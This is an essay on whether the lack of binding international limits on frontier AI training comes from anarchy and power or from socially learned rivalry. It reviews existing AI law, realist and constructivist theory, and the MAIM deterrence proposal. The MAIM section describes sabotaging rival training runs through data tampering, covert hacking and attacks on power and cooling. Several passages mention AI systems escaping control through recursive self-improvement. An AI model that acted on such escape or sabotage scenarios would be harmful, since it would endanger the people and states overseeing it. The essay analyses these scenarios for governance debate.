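# Is the Absence of Binding International Rules for Frontier AI Structural or Socially Produced?

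## What rules are missing, and what do "structural" and "socially produced" mean?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train such a model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts text and carries out tasks well. Only a handful of companies do frontier training, most of them in the United States and China. As of December 2026, no binding international rule limits it. A company whose own government does not object can train a model of any size and capability without breaching a treaty on AI.

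International relations, the study of how states deal with one another, offers two well-known explanations for a gap of this kind. Structural realism holds that anarchy and the distribution of power among states explain the main patterns of international politics. Anarchy here means the absence of an authority above states that can make and enforce rules, not disorder. Realists argue that under anarchy states practise self-help, relying on their own means for security because they can trust no one else to provide it. A government in that position will hesitate to slow its AI companies while a rival's companies carry on. Constructivism holds that shared ideas shape what states want, whom they fear and how they respond to anarchy. On that view, states and firms have taught each other to expect a rivalry in AI, and they could in principle learn to expect something else.

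### The missing rule

A binding rule creates a legal obligation, unlike a pledge, a declaration or a company policy. A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, whether or not it is law. Binding rules and norms can coincide (most people think torturing prisoners is wrong, and treaties forbid it), but either can exist without the other.

International AI governance includes many non-binding measures. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites an inventory in which international organisations launched 166 regulatory initiatives on AI between 2015 and 2021, against 154 by national authorities. It found no central regulator among them. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) still described the results of AI diplomacy as soft law, meaning guidelines, recommendations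 and declarations without legal force. Companies' voluntary safety policies and the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to open in 2026 also create no legal duty to limit training.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns against building superhuman AI, contains a draft of the kind of rule that is missing. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the total number of arithmetical steps in a run. The coalition would check compliance by tracking AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out thresholds above which states would monitor or prohibit training. The draft comes from campaigners, so it is no guide to what governments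 would accept, but it does define the missing rule as a limit on training itself, with a duty on states to keep their companies below it.

### The rules that exist

The nearest thing to a global treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024), which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, but states outside Europe can join the convention. Parties must keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention covers public authorities and the private actors that work for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other measures.

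The convention's exclusions cover most frontier training. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law. National defence is fully excluded. Article 3 also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. A training run normally develops a system that nobody can use yet, so the convention would not ordinarily apply to it even if every state with a frontier lab had ratified the convention. It does oblige parties to exchange information on risks that arise in research, and to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI.

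The convention is also not in force. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three of the organisation's member states, and a three-month waiting period follows. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in its treaty register, showed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four further ratifications must come from states that are. Even if all four had come in the last days of October, the convention would not have entered into force before February 2027. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified, and China has not signed.

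When it ratified, the EU declared that it would carry out its duties regarding private companies through its own AI Act. The Act binds companies that train frontier models, wherever they are based, if they put a general-purpose model on the European market. As adopted in 2024, it requires these providers to keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can impose fines and can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

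The Act gives the Commission no express power to halt a training run. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Exceeding its FLOP threshold triggers duties, whereas the figures in the MIRI draft would be upper limits. The prospect of losing the European market may still influence what a company chooses to train, but the Act exerts that pressure by restricting what can be sold there.

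Such leverage would not address much of the concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. A research centre at Fudan University, summarising an argument by the American AI company Anthropic, describes a threshold beyond which new models would no longer depend on human research cycles. A model could do that work inside the laboratory before any customer used it.

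*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that US states were legislating without a comprehensive federal law. Two of the three panellists in the report doubted that Congress would pass one within a year. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it does not empower the state to stop a training run. Penalties can reach $1 million, according to *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

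Bills before Congress would go further. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act applies to developers that train models above 10^26 operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model, including its internal use, on finding "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public. Either bill could stop a training run in the United States, but neither is law, and neither would cover a Chinese company training in China.

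China had no unified national statute on AI in early November 2026, though the government planned to speed up work on one, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Its binding rules are in narrower instruments. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst whom The Indian Express interviewed in 2026, points to the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which apply to companies that offer such a service to the public in mainland China. These companies must follow rules on how they handle and annotate training data, and regulators may inspect that data and the algorithms. The Measures therefore cover more of the training process than a pure product rule would, but a company's duties still depend on its offering a public service, and Zhao describes no power to cap a training run.

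A newer Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, lists recursive self-improvement as a risk and calls for developers to validate safety during training. Mills presents it as mandatory, but Zhao calls it guidance, which fits its origin in a technical standards committee rather than a legislature or ministry.

The American and Chinese governments have both turned to export controls as a binding control over frontier models. Fried (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's frontier models in June 2026. In October, Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 items, including AI models, to their catalogue of export-controlled technologies, and companies had to register exports from the day of the announcement, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese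 AI* (2026). These measures govern who abroad can obtain a technology, but they don't limit what a company may train at home.

### What "structural" can mean

People who call the missing limit structural may mean that it results from anarchy, in the sense that no court or police force could compel the United States or China to accept a limit, or punish either for cheating on one. But anarchy was just as present when states negotiated the Council of Europe's convention, and when the members of the EU built common institutions that can fine a company across 27 countries. Because anarchy is constant, it cannot by itself explain why one rule exists and another does not.

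The distribution of power does vary. A state may refuse a limit that would end its lead or keep it in second place. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, which means slowing or staging frontier training so that safeguards can keep up. He paired this with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Zhao told The Indian Express that Beijing would probably weigh the competitive effects of such a package as well as its safety benefits. If the distribution of power explains the absence of binding rules, the chances of a limit should change as the gap between the United States and China widens or closes.

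Another kind of claim is about the technology itself. Some activities are hard to restrict, whoever the rivals are, because they are easy to hide or copy. Zhao observes that once people have downloaded the weights of an open model, its developer can do little to withdraw it. The largest training runs are harder to hide because they need great numbers of chips, and the MIRI draft bases its checks on this. Recursive self-improvement would also belong here, because if a small lead could quickly grow into a large one, a state that paused briefly might fall far behind.

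The last meaning is market competition, the one most often confused with anarchy. Zhao points out that financial pressure can speed firms up or slow them down: a company that must show investors growth has reason to release products faster, while one whose computing costs exceed its funds may postpone training. Either way, firms compete under the authority of governments. The US government has authority over every American laboratory and could enact the FRONTIER Act. Anarchy can explain its failure to do so only indirectly, through legislators' fear of a foreign rival. That fear is present in Washington, where the head of a technology trade group praised the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 for stressing American leadership in AI. Yet much of the argument over federal law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)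 recounts it, is about whether Congress should override state laws. That disagreement could continue even without a foreign rival.

### What "socially produced" can mean

The phrase "socially produced" is no more exact. It may refer to shared beliefs. Natorski examined documents from the United Nations, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) and other bodies, and found that they repeatedly present AI as inevitable and as the start of a new era. If governments take ever more capable systems for granted, a limit on training can drop off the agenda before anyone has argued against it. Natorski's evidence shows what governments were willing to endorse, but not that any of them would have sought a limit if the language had been different.

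Identity is a separate matter and concerns who the actors take themselves and each other to be. A government may welcome an ally's training run and fear a rival's, even if the chips and code are identical. In September 2026 a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security. The spokesman replied, according to The Indian Express, that spreading narratives of threat would only disrupt global AI governance. His reply is close to a constructivist argument, though the Chinese government has an obvious interest in making it.

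Some actors also profit from weak rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose head praised the White House framework, wants one national standard in place of many state laws. Its chief economist estimated that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. Lobbying is a social process, but the interest behind it is material, so a realist could accept this explanation too. Tallberg and colleagues avoid having to classify lobbying as one or the other by treating power, interests, ideas and non-state actors as separate lines of explanation. Actors who want weak rules don't always get them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

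### Origin, change and permission

Whether a condition is structural or socially produced does not determine how easily it can change. Which side of the road a country drives on is pure convention, but no driver can change it alone, because each has to do what the others do. Sweden was able to switch from the left to the right on 3 September 1967 because its government set the date and bound everyone to it. States have no such government above them, so a habit of rivalry that each state expects of the others may be very hard to change, even if only those expectations sustain it. Structural conditions sometimes change quickly, as when the American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years.

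Anarchy, the lack of a world authority, may also permit the absence of a limit without causing it, a possibility that the choice between "structural" and "socially produced" obscures. Anarchy explains why nobody can impose a limit on Washington or Beijing against their will, but not why they would be unwilling to accept one. Explaining that unwillingness requires an additional fact, such as a fear of falling behind, a belief that no promise could be checked, the influence of an industry, or inattention, and that fact may be material or social.

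Realists reply that under anarchy no government can be sure what another will intend in ten years, so anarchy alone is enough to make states fear each other. If they are right, anarchy causes the absence of binding rules rather than just permitting it, and any two states in the position of the United States and China would refuse a limit, whatever they had learned to think of each other.

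## Why do structural realists expect states to rely on themselves?

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of how anarchy, the absence of a world government, could by itself make states fear one another and shape how they behave. States with very different rulers, religions and economies had behaved so similarly for centuries, arming themselves and allying against whichever power threatened to dominate, that Waltz looked for the cause in the situation they shared.

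### From anarchy to self-help

Waltz described a political system by its ordering principle, the character of its units, and the distribution of capabilities among them. The ordering principle is the relation of authority between the units. A government has the right to command within its own country, but no state has the right to command another.

That difference affects what the units are like. A health ministry needs no army, because another ministry has one. A state that gave up its army to concentrate on medicine would depend on other states for protection and could not make them provide it. Each state therefore taxes, polices and defends itself, which is why Waltz called states "like units". States differ greatly in how well they do these things, and Waltz called this the distribution of capabilities. Anarchy and the likeness of states hardly ever change, so most of the variation in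 his theory comes from the distribution of capabilities, above all from the number of great powers.

Waltz borrowed his explanation from economics. Firms pursuing their own profit create a competitive market that none of them designed, and a firm that ignores the market goes bankrupt. Waltz thought that states likewise created the international system without intending to and were then constrained by it. Its structure affects them "through socialization of the actors and through competition among them", according to reading notes on adambrown.info that quote his book.

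Competition harms states that neglect their own security and leads the rest to copy whoever succeeds. In Waltz's example, the other continental powers copied Prussia's general staff after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Socialisation is the pressure to behave as other states do. Here Waltz cites the Bolsheviks, who at first scorned diplomacy as a bourgeois habit but by 1922 had envoys negotiating at Genoa in the ordinary way. Neither mechanism requires a state to be greedy, or even very clever, as long as most states want to survive and those that behave imprudently suffer for it.

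*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992), a Dutch restatement of the theory, points out that states learn by trial and error what their environment requires, so the better protected a state is from the results of its mistakes, the longer it can persist in them. The United States and China are large, rich and nuclear-armed, and neither would disappear because it had misjudged AI policy for a few years. Competition can therefore hardly have selected their present policies by eliminating states with other policies. If Waltz's mechanism affects frontier training, it must work mainly through imitation and fear of what a rival might do later.

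The theory is also about states, but companies train the models. Waltz's answer, which Lieshout quotes, was that "when the crunch comes, states remake the rules by which other actors operate". The temporary American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit that view. A realist would expect governments to leave the companies alone while the stakes seem commercial, and to take control as the stakes begin to seem military.

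In a later article, Waltz called nuclear weapons perhaps the greatest change in history in what individual states could do. He wrote that they had decisively altered how some states provided for their security, but that international politics remained a self-help arena. Advanced AI would presumably also leave this structure in place, unless it made a single state powerful enough to dictate to all the others. Anarchy would then end, because there would be an authority above the other states.

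### Cheating and relative gains

States sign thousands of agreements even under self-help, but realists point to two obstacles that make agreements on security scarce. One is cheating. Nobody can enforce a promise between states, so a government that honours a limit on training may find that its rival has carried on in secret. How well inspectors could detect this depends on technical details of chips and data centres.

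The other obstacle to cooperation, which remains even if nobody cheats, is concern about relative gains. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argued that states also compare what they get from a deal with what their rival gets, because a partner that gains more from an honest bargain may later use the surplus to coerce them. He was criticizing neoliberal institutionalists such as Robert Keohane, who accepted that states were rational and lived under anarchy but thought that institutions could make cooperation worthwhile by exposing cheats and giving states a reputation to protect. According to Grieco, they had dealt with cheating but overlooked relative gains altogether.

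Grieco expressed the worry as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is a state's own gain from a deal, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies.

Suppose a deal is worth 3 to one side and 5 to the other, and k is the weight each side gives to the gap between their gains. At k = 1, the side with the smaller gain values the deal at 3 − 1 × (5 − 3) = 1 and accepts. At k = 2, it values the deal at 3 − 2 × (5 − 3) = −1 and refuses, although it would have been 3 better off in absolute terms. It is indifferent at k = 1.5. The gap makes the deal more attractive to the other side, which at k = 2 values it at 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 and so is keener to sign.

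The formula leaves room for bargaining. At k = 2, the side that stands to gain more could save the deal by giving the other side slightly more than 0.2 units of its gains, which would bring the split to about 3.2 and 4.8. Relative gains therefore block an agreement only where the parties cannot divide the benefits finely enough, or where the compensation would itself be dangerous to give. Compensation may well be too dangerous in the case of AI, since the obvious form for a country behind in frontier training is access to chips, which Amodei's proposal for pacing would deny China.

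The design of a limit also affects who gains more. A freeze on all training would preserve the leader's advantage, which the country behind might find intolerable. A cap on the size of training runs would let that country scale up until it reached the cap, which would give the leader reason to object. Either objection could prevent an agreement even if it would make both countries safer.

Lieshout accepts most of Grieco's premises but finds two faults in his argument. One is that Grieco wrote as though a state would refuse any deal from which its partner gained more, but under the formula, a state with a low enough k accepts some of these deals. Lieshout's example is a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. At k = 0.7, its value to the first state is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts.

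The other fault matters more for AI. Grieco compared the deal with zero instead of with what would happen without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Likewise, if both governments believed that unlimited training might produce an AI system nobody could control, having no limit would be worth well below zero, and a deal worth −1 under Grieco's formula could be the better choice. Conversely, a government that expects to win the competition may prefer the status quo even to a deal that favours it.

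Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter a great deal between two rivals but much less among many states, because a state that falls slightly behind one partner may be gaining on several others. Robert Powell argued that their importance depends on the cost of war, because a gap in gains is dangerous if the side that comes out ahead could benefit from using force. The exchange that followed did not settle the matter. Grieco accused Snidal of assuming the realist problem away, and thought Powell's model constructive but incomplete. In frontier training, two countries are far ahead of the rest, which is close to the case in which even Snidal would expect relative gains to matter a great deal.

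### Why a compounding lead raises k

Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than between allies, higher on security matters than on economic ones, and higher wherever a state could easily convert its gains into power. AI developers sell the same general-purpose models to businesses and armies, which suggests a high k, and compounding would raise it further.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons in his 2022 handbook chapter *AI Governance*. He uses the term "strategic gradient" for the extra security or power that a state gets from each further advance. The gradient flattened for nuclear weapons because once a country could be sure of retaliating after an attack, its 300th warhead added little. Dafoe cited China's decision to keep fewer than 300 for nearly six decades, although China has since built well beyond that number. He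 suggests that the gradient for AI may stay steep, so that no state ever reaches a level at which it can safely stop.

Recursive self-improvement would make falling behind even more dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. They add that even a tenfold overall speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. A country one year behind would then lag by what had previously been ten years of progress, and it might never catch up.

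Suppose k in the worked example is only 0.5, so that the deal worth 3 and 5 has a value of 2 to the weaker side. If the rival's advantage of 2 doubles twice before the weaker side can respond, while the weaker side's own gain stays at 3, the gap grows to 8 and the deal is worth 3 − 0.5 × 8 = −1. A government that foresees the doubling will turn the deal down today, as it would have with a k of 2 and no doubling, even if it is no more hostile or suspicious than before.

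All of this depends on whether leads in AI compound. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if rivals quickly copy whatever the leader discovers, then the gap shrinks and k should fall. Dafoe says that AI assets and innovation are far more widely spread than nuclear ones were. This makes AI harder to control, as he points out, but it also gives a country that has fallen behind some hope of catching up.

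### Offensive and defensive realism

Realists agree that anarchy makes states fearful, but they disagree about how states should respond. John Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, starts from five assumptions in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001): anarchy prevails, great powers can hurt one another, none can be certain of another's intentions, all want to survive, and all act rationally. He concludes that a great power is safest when it dominates, and that it should gain as much power as it can because it never knows how much will be enough. On this view, a government that leads in frontier AI training would be foolish to give up its lead, and one that trails should accept limits only if they help it catch up.

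Defensive realists developed Waltz's view that states want enough power to be secure and that those who seek more provoke others to combine against them. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, depends on whether offence has the advantage and whether offensive and defensive postures look different. If offence has the advantage, it is easier to take territory or destroy an enemy's forces than to protect one's own, so waiting is dangerous. If the two postures look different, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor's preparations reveal its intentions.

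| | Others can tell offensive from defensive postures | Others cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage** | States can protect themselves without threatening anyone; the most stable case | Arming causes alarm, but states can usually still make themselves secure |
| **Offence has the advantage** | Attack is tempting, but preparations for it give warning | Every state's precautions look like a threat and waiting is risky; the most dangerous case |

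Frontier AI seems to belong in the bottom right-hand corner. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Dafoe stresses that the peaceful and military uses of AI are hard to separate, and an outsider watching a training run by satellite could not tell which use the developer intended. But neither condition is permanent. AI that finds and repairs software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them would help defence, and inspections could show whether a data centre was serving customers or training a more powerful model. For a defensive realist, such changes could make limits on AI possible even if governments still did not trust each other.

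Charles Glaser took the argument furthest in *Realists as Optimists* (1994/95). He argued that self-help requires a state only to look after its own security, and that cooperation can be the best way to do so, though he thought other realists had assumed that the state must compete. An arms race may leave a state worse off if it loses, or if its success frightens the rival into acting rashly. When those risks outweigh the risk of being cheated, a prudent and entirely selfish state will prefer arms control. Its willingness to accept limits may also persuade the rival that it does not plan to attack.

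Glaser's case looks stronger for frontier training than for most weapons if one accepts that an AI system may escape its maker's control. A missile mainly endangers the country it is aimed at, but Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that let AI systems design their successors at full speed would probably lose control of them and endanger everyone, including itself. Mearsheimer's reply to Glaser still applies, because a state can fake good intentions, or hold them sincerely and later change its mind. If a few months of secret training were enough to win, even a small chance of cheating could outweigh the benefits of restraint.

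Mearsheimer and Glaser both start from anarchy, but Mearsheimer concludes that states will race and Glaser that a treaty is possible, so realism is less definite than it first appears. Some political scientists complain that defensive realists saved the theory by adding so many conditions that little distinctively realist remains. Jervis's variables can at least be observed, so we can say in advance what would have to change before a limit became likely.

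### What realists make of norms and institutions

Most realists expect little from norms and institutions. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95), Mearsheimer argued that institutions reflect the distribution of power, and that the strongest states set them up to serve their own interests and obey the rules only when it suits them. Realists view norms in the same way, so if powerful states condemn a practice, a realist will first ask whether those states have any use for it themselves.

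Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that it is odd for governments to put so much money and effort into institutions if the institutions achieve nothing. Mearsheimer had attributed this investment to American policymakers' hostility towards realism, which drew them to a more congenial theory. Keohane and Martin found such a collective delusion hard to reconcile with realism's dominant role. They also argued that institutions can ease worries about relative gains by giving each side reliable information about what the other is getting.

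The existing rules on AI fit Mearsheimer's account. The Council of Europe's convention, for example, has exclusions for defence and national security, where he would expect states to want to remain free to act. But this fit proves little by itself, because a realist can attribute a strong norm to the interests of powerful states and a weak norm to their indifference, so any norm seems to confirm the theory. A fair test needs a norm that requires a powerful state to give up something it wants, and evidence that the state could have broken the norm and gained.

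### From great powers to AI laboratories

Dafoe applies the realist picture of anarchy to AI most directly. He writes that under anarchy each state can ultimately resort to force, so every agreement is open to renegotiation or threat. Even where states agree on a goal, they may fail to build the institutions it requires. Nearly everyone thinks nuclear war would be a disaster, yet governments have not reduced the world's arsenals to the low hundreds of warheads. American military policy long favoured keeping a human involved in decisions to use autonomous weapons, but its supporters conceded that they could not maintain this control where a response had to be instant.

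He argues that competitors in any high-stakes contest feel pressure to sacrifice any value, such as safety or privacy, that conflicts with performance. The pressure also reaches domestic politics. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a congressional hearing included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook was using international rivalry as a reason for its own government to leave it alone, whether or not the rivalry was very relevant.

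Dafoe is not a strict structural realist, though, because he considers motives that do not follow from anarchy. He thinks leaders may race for prestige or because they value winning for its own sake, and that each side may sincerely believe its own laboratories are more careful than the other's. He also regards treaties, norms and impartial international bodies as possible ways out of the race, but warns that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose secrets the other needs to keep.

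*Superintelligence Strategy* bases a policy on similar premises. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Like Waltz, they start from self-help. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing and so continue itself. But they also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would not wait for the outcome before responding.

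Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares strike first. If one state tried to build an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, its rivals would be endangered if it lost control of the system and dominated if it kept control. They would therefore have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. Insiders could tamper with the data, and hackers could quietly spoil the training run or attack the data centre's cooling and power supply. Missiles would be a last resort. Expecting this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the leading AI powers are already in this situation, and that it requires no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that they all recognise it.

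Such a standoff would restrain frontier training without any binding rule, which makes it the most thoroughly realist answer to the missing limit. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, were among those who questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in 2025. Mutual assured destruction discourages states from using weapons they already have, whereas MAIM would have to stop a rival from acquiring a capability, which makes it more like a threat of preventive attack. The record of such threats is less reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

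They would answer that sabotaging a training run is far easier and less bloody than bombing a reactor. Large training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so a saboteur could pass off the damage as an ordinary failure. This helps the attacker but weakens the deterrent, because victims who blame bad luck learn nothing about their rival's resolve and try again. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready to act, which means giving up at least some of the secrecy that makes sabotage easy.

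Critics can also object that AI progresses gradually, so no obvious moment separates ordinary development from a bid for dominance. A state may therefore attack a harmless project or act too late. To address this, the paper proposes that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Burying data centres out of reach would make construction take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. The danger of a wider war would remain, and Dafoe warned in 2022 that using force to end a race can be as risky as the race itself.

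The plan also relies on agreement more than its opening pages suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, much as the 1972 American–Soviet treaty restricted missile defences. They propose verification and a joint off-switch, and expect the standoff to give way eventually to slow, internationally supervised development. In this plan, states threaten each other until they are willing to cooperate, then cooperate because it makes them safer, which is closer to Glaser's view than to Mearsheimer's.

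### What realists predict, and what would count against them

Realists of every kind should expect the United States and China to sign declarations and open dialogues long before either accepts a limit on its own AI training. They should expect the first binding agreements to keep dangerous AI from third parties, such as terrorists, because neither power would lose its position under such an agreement. They should also expect countries that fall behind to copy the leader's methods.

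Offensive and defensive realists disagree about when the two leading states would accept a limit on themselves. Offensive realists would expect one only if the stronger state imposed it, or if both sides thought it improved their position. Defensive realists would expect a limit to become more likely with better verification, or with evidence that defence was gaining on offence, even if the two governments disliked each other as much as ever.

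The absence of a limit up to December 2026 is consistent with all these predictions, but equally with inattention or successful lobbying. A better test would examine why states refused limits. If American officials refused a limit they believed they could verify, chiefly to protect domestic companies, realists would have predicted the outcome but explained it wrongly. The evidence against the theory would be stronger if the leading state accepted a limit that let its rival catch up, without being coerced or believing that the limit would avert a greater danger.

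In Grieco's formula, k depends on whether the partner is an ally or an adversary, so Washington would presumably worry less about a huge training run in London than about one in Shanghai. This difference is harder for realists to explain. They may reply that Britain is weaker than China and depends on American protection, which is true and explains part of the difference. Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist, would say the rest comes from what the governments have learned to think of each other.

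## Why do constructivists say that self-help is made by states?

Constructivists agree with realists that states mostly rely on themselves for security, but they think states learned to do so by dealing with one another. In their view, anarchy permitted self-help but did not require it. The American political scientist Alexander Wendt, who did most to develop this argument, pointed out in *Constructing International Politics* (1995) that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones. No authority stands above any of the three countries, and judging by warheads alone, Britain would be the greater danger. The United States worries more about North Korea because of what it has learned to expect of each government, which Waltz's definition of structure leaves out.

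Money, marriage and sovereignty exist only because people agree on them, unlike bombs and rivers. Ruggie (1998), in *What Makes the World Hang Together*, calls these "social facts". A social fact can persist even when an individual doubts it. A baker who thinks money is an illusion will still sell bread for a banknote, because the baker's suppliers will accept it too. Constructivists think self-help is real in the same way.

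### What anarchy leaves open

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, argued that self-help follows neither logically nor causally from anarchy. It does not follow logically because, if we know only that no government stands above states and how much power each state has, we cannot deduce whether two states are friends or enemies, whether they recognise each other's borders, or whether either wants to overturn the existing order. American military power has a different meaning for Canada than for Cuba, although both are much weaker neighbours of the United States. To predict behaviour, we also need to know how states see themselves and each other, which Wendt calls the structure of identities and interests. Self-help is only one possible structure of this kind.

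He distinguishes three security systems. In a competitive system, each state regards another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states care about their own gains and are indifferent to those of others. Both are forms of self-help because each state looks after itself. In a cooperative system, states treat each state's security as a shared responsibility.

Grieco's formula for relative gains can express the difference, although Wendt does not use it. In an individualistic system, k, a state's sensitivity to the gap in gains, is zero, so in the earlier deal worth 3 to one side and 5 to the other, the side with the smaller gain values the deal at 3. If k is −0.5, that side values the deal at 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, halfway between the two gains, because it gives its partner's gain the same weight as its own. Grieco ruled out negative values of k, but in Wendt's view k depends on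 how states have treated each other, so a theory that starts from a fixed k assumes what it most needs to explain.

Wendt also found support in Waltz's earlier work. *Man, the State, and War* (1959) treated anarchy as a permissive cause, meaning that it allows wars to happen but something else, such as a ruler's ambition, has to start them. Twenty years later, Waltz wrote as though anarchy produced power politics by itself. Wendt wanted to return to the earlier view.

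### A first meeting

Even if anarchy doesn't entail self-help, it might still always cause it. Wendt tests this with a thought experiment about two actors that meet for the first time. Both want to survive and have some means of doing harm, but neither has a drive to conquer. A realist would advise each to assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal.

Wendt replies that people could not live together if they acted on everything that might happen. They act on what is probable, and before either side has acted, neither has reason to think an attack is probable. In his example, we would treat aliens as enemies if they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York. But if one ship arrived with what seemed to be a peaceful message, we would stay alert and probably try to reassure its crew in return.

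From there, the two sides form expectations through repeated exchanges. One side makes a gesture. The other guesses what it means, partly from how it looks and partly by asking what it would itself intend by such a gesture, and responds. The first side then interprets that response. Each exchange reinforces some beliefs about the other side and discourages others, until the two have settled ideas of who they are to each other. These ideas shape what they want. A state whose neighbours have repeatedly threatened it comes to define safety as something it must secure against them. When its neighbours see it arming, they come to define their own safety in the same way.

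Gestures can be badly misread. The student website E-International Relations retells an episode in which Columbus had a drum played and told his young men to dance, to entice some people in a boat to come closer. The people in the boat put down their oars, strung their bows and shot at his ships, perhaps because they took it for a war dance. Columbus responded with crossbow fire. Wendt allows for such errors, but the episode also suggests that everyone comes to a first meeting with ideas about strangers, an objection that Naeem Inayatullah and David Blaney raised against him.

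Wendt later accepted much of this. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), he wrote that the Spanish conquerors of the Americas acted on ideas they had brought from home, and that the encounter might have gone differently if they had held other ideas. Anarchy keeps its permissive role in this account, but what happens inside a society may matter more than its first exchanges with others.

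### How one aggressor can change the rest

On this account, states could learn trust as easily as fear, so Wendt has to explain why so many learned fear. He points to predators, states that have become disposed to aggression for whatever reason. If one of two states is a predator, the other must arm or suffer for it. Among many states, a single aggressor can force all the rest to compete, because no higher authority protects them.

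This comes close to realism, and Wendt admits that the argument is compelling. Unlike Waltz, he holds that a predator must actually appear to produce self-help, and that its effect depends on whether states already trust each other when it does. If they do, they will probably defend any member that is attacked. Wendt's example is the coalition against Iraq in 1991. States that distrust each other will struggle to combine, and their alliance is likely to break up once the aggressor has gone.

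What other states can do about aggression also depends on its origin. If it comes from a country's domestic politics, they may have to compete until they defeat the country or it changes from within. If it comes from how others treated the country in the past, they may be able to undo it by reassurance. Wendt suggests Nazi Germany as a possible case of aggression learned from earlier victimisation. The example is awkward, because Britain and France tried reassurance at Munich in September 1938, and German troops entered Prague less than six months later. Even when past mistreatment causes aggression, reassurance may come too late to undo it.

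### Three routes out of self-help

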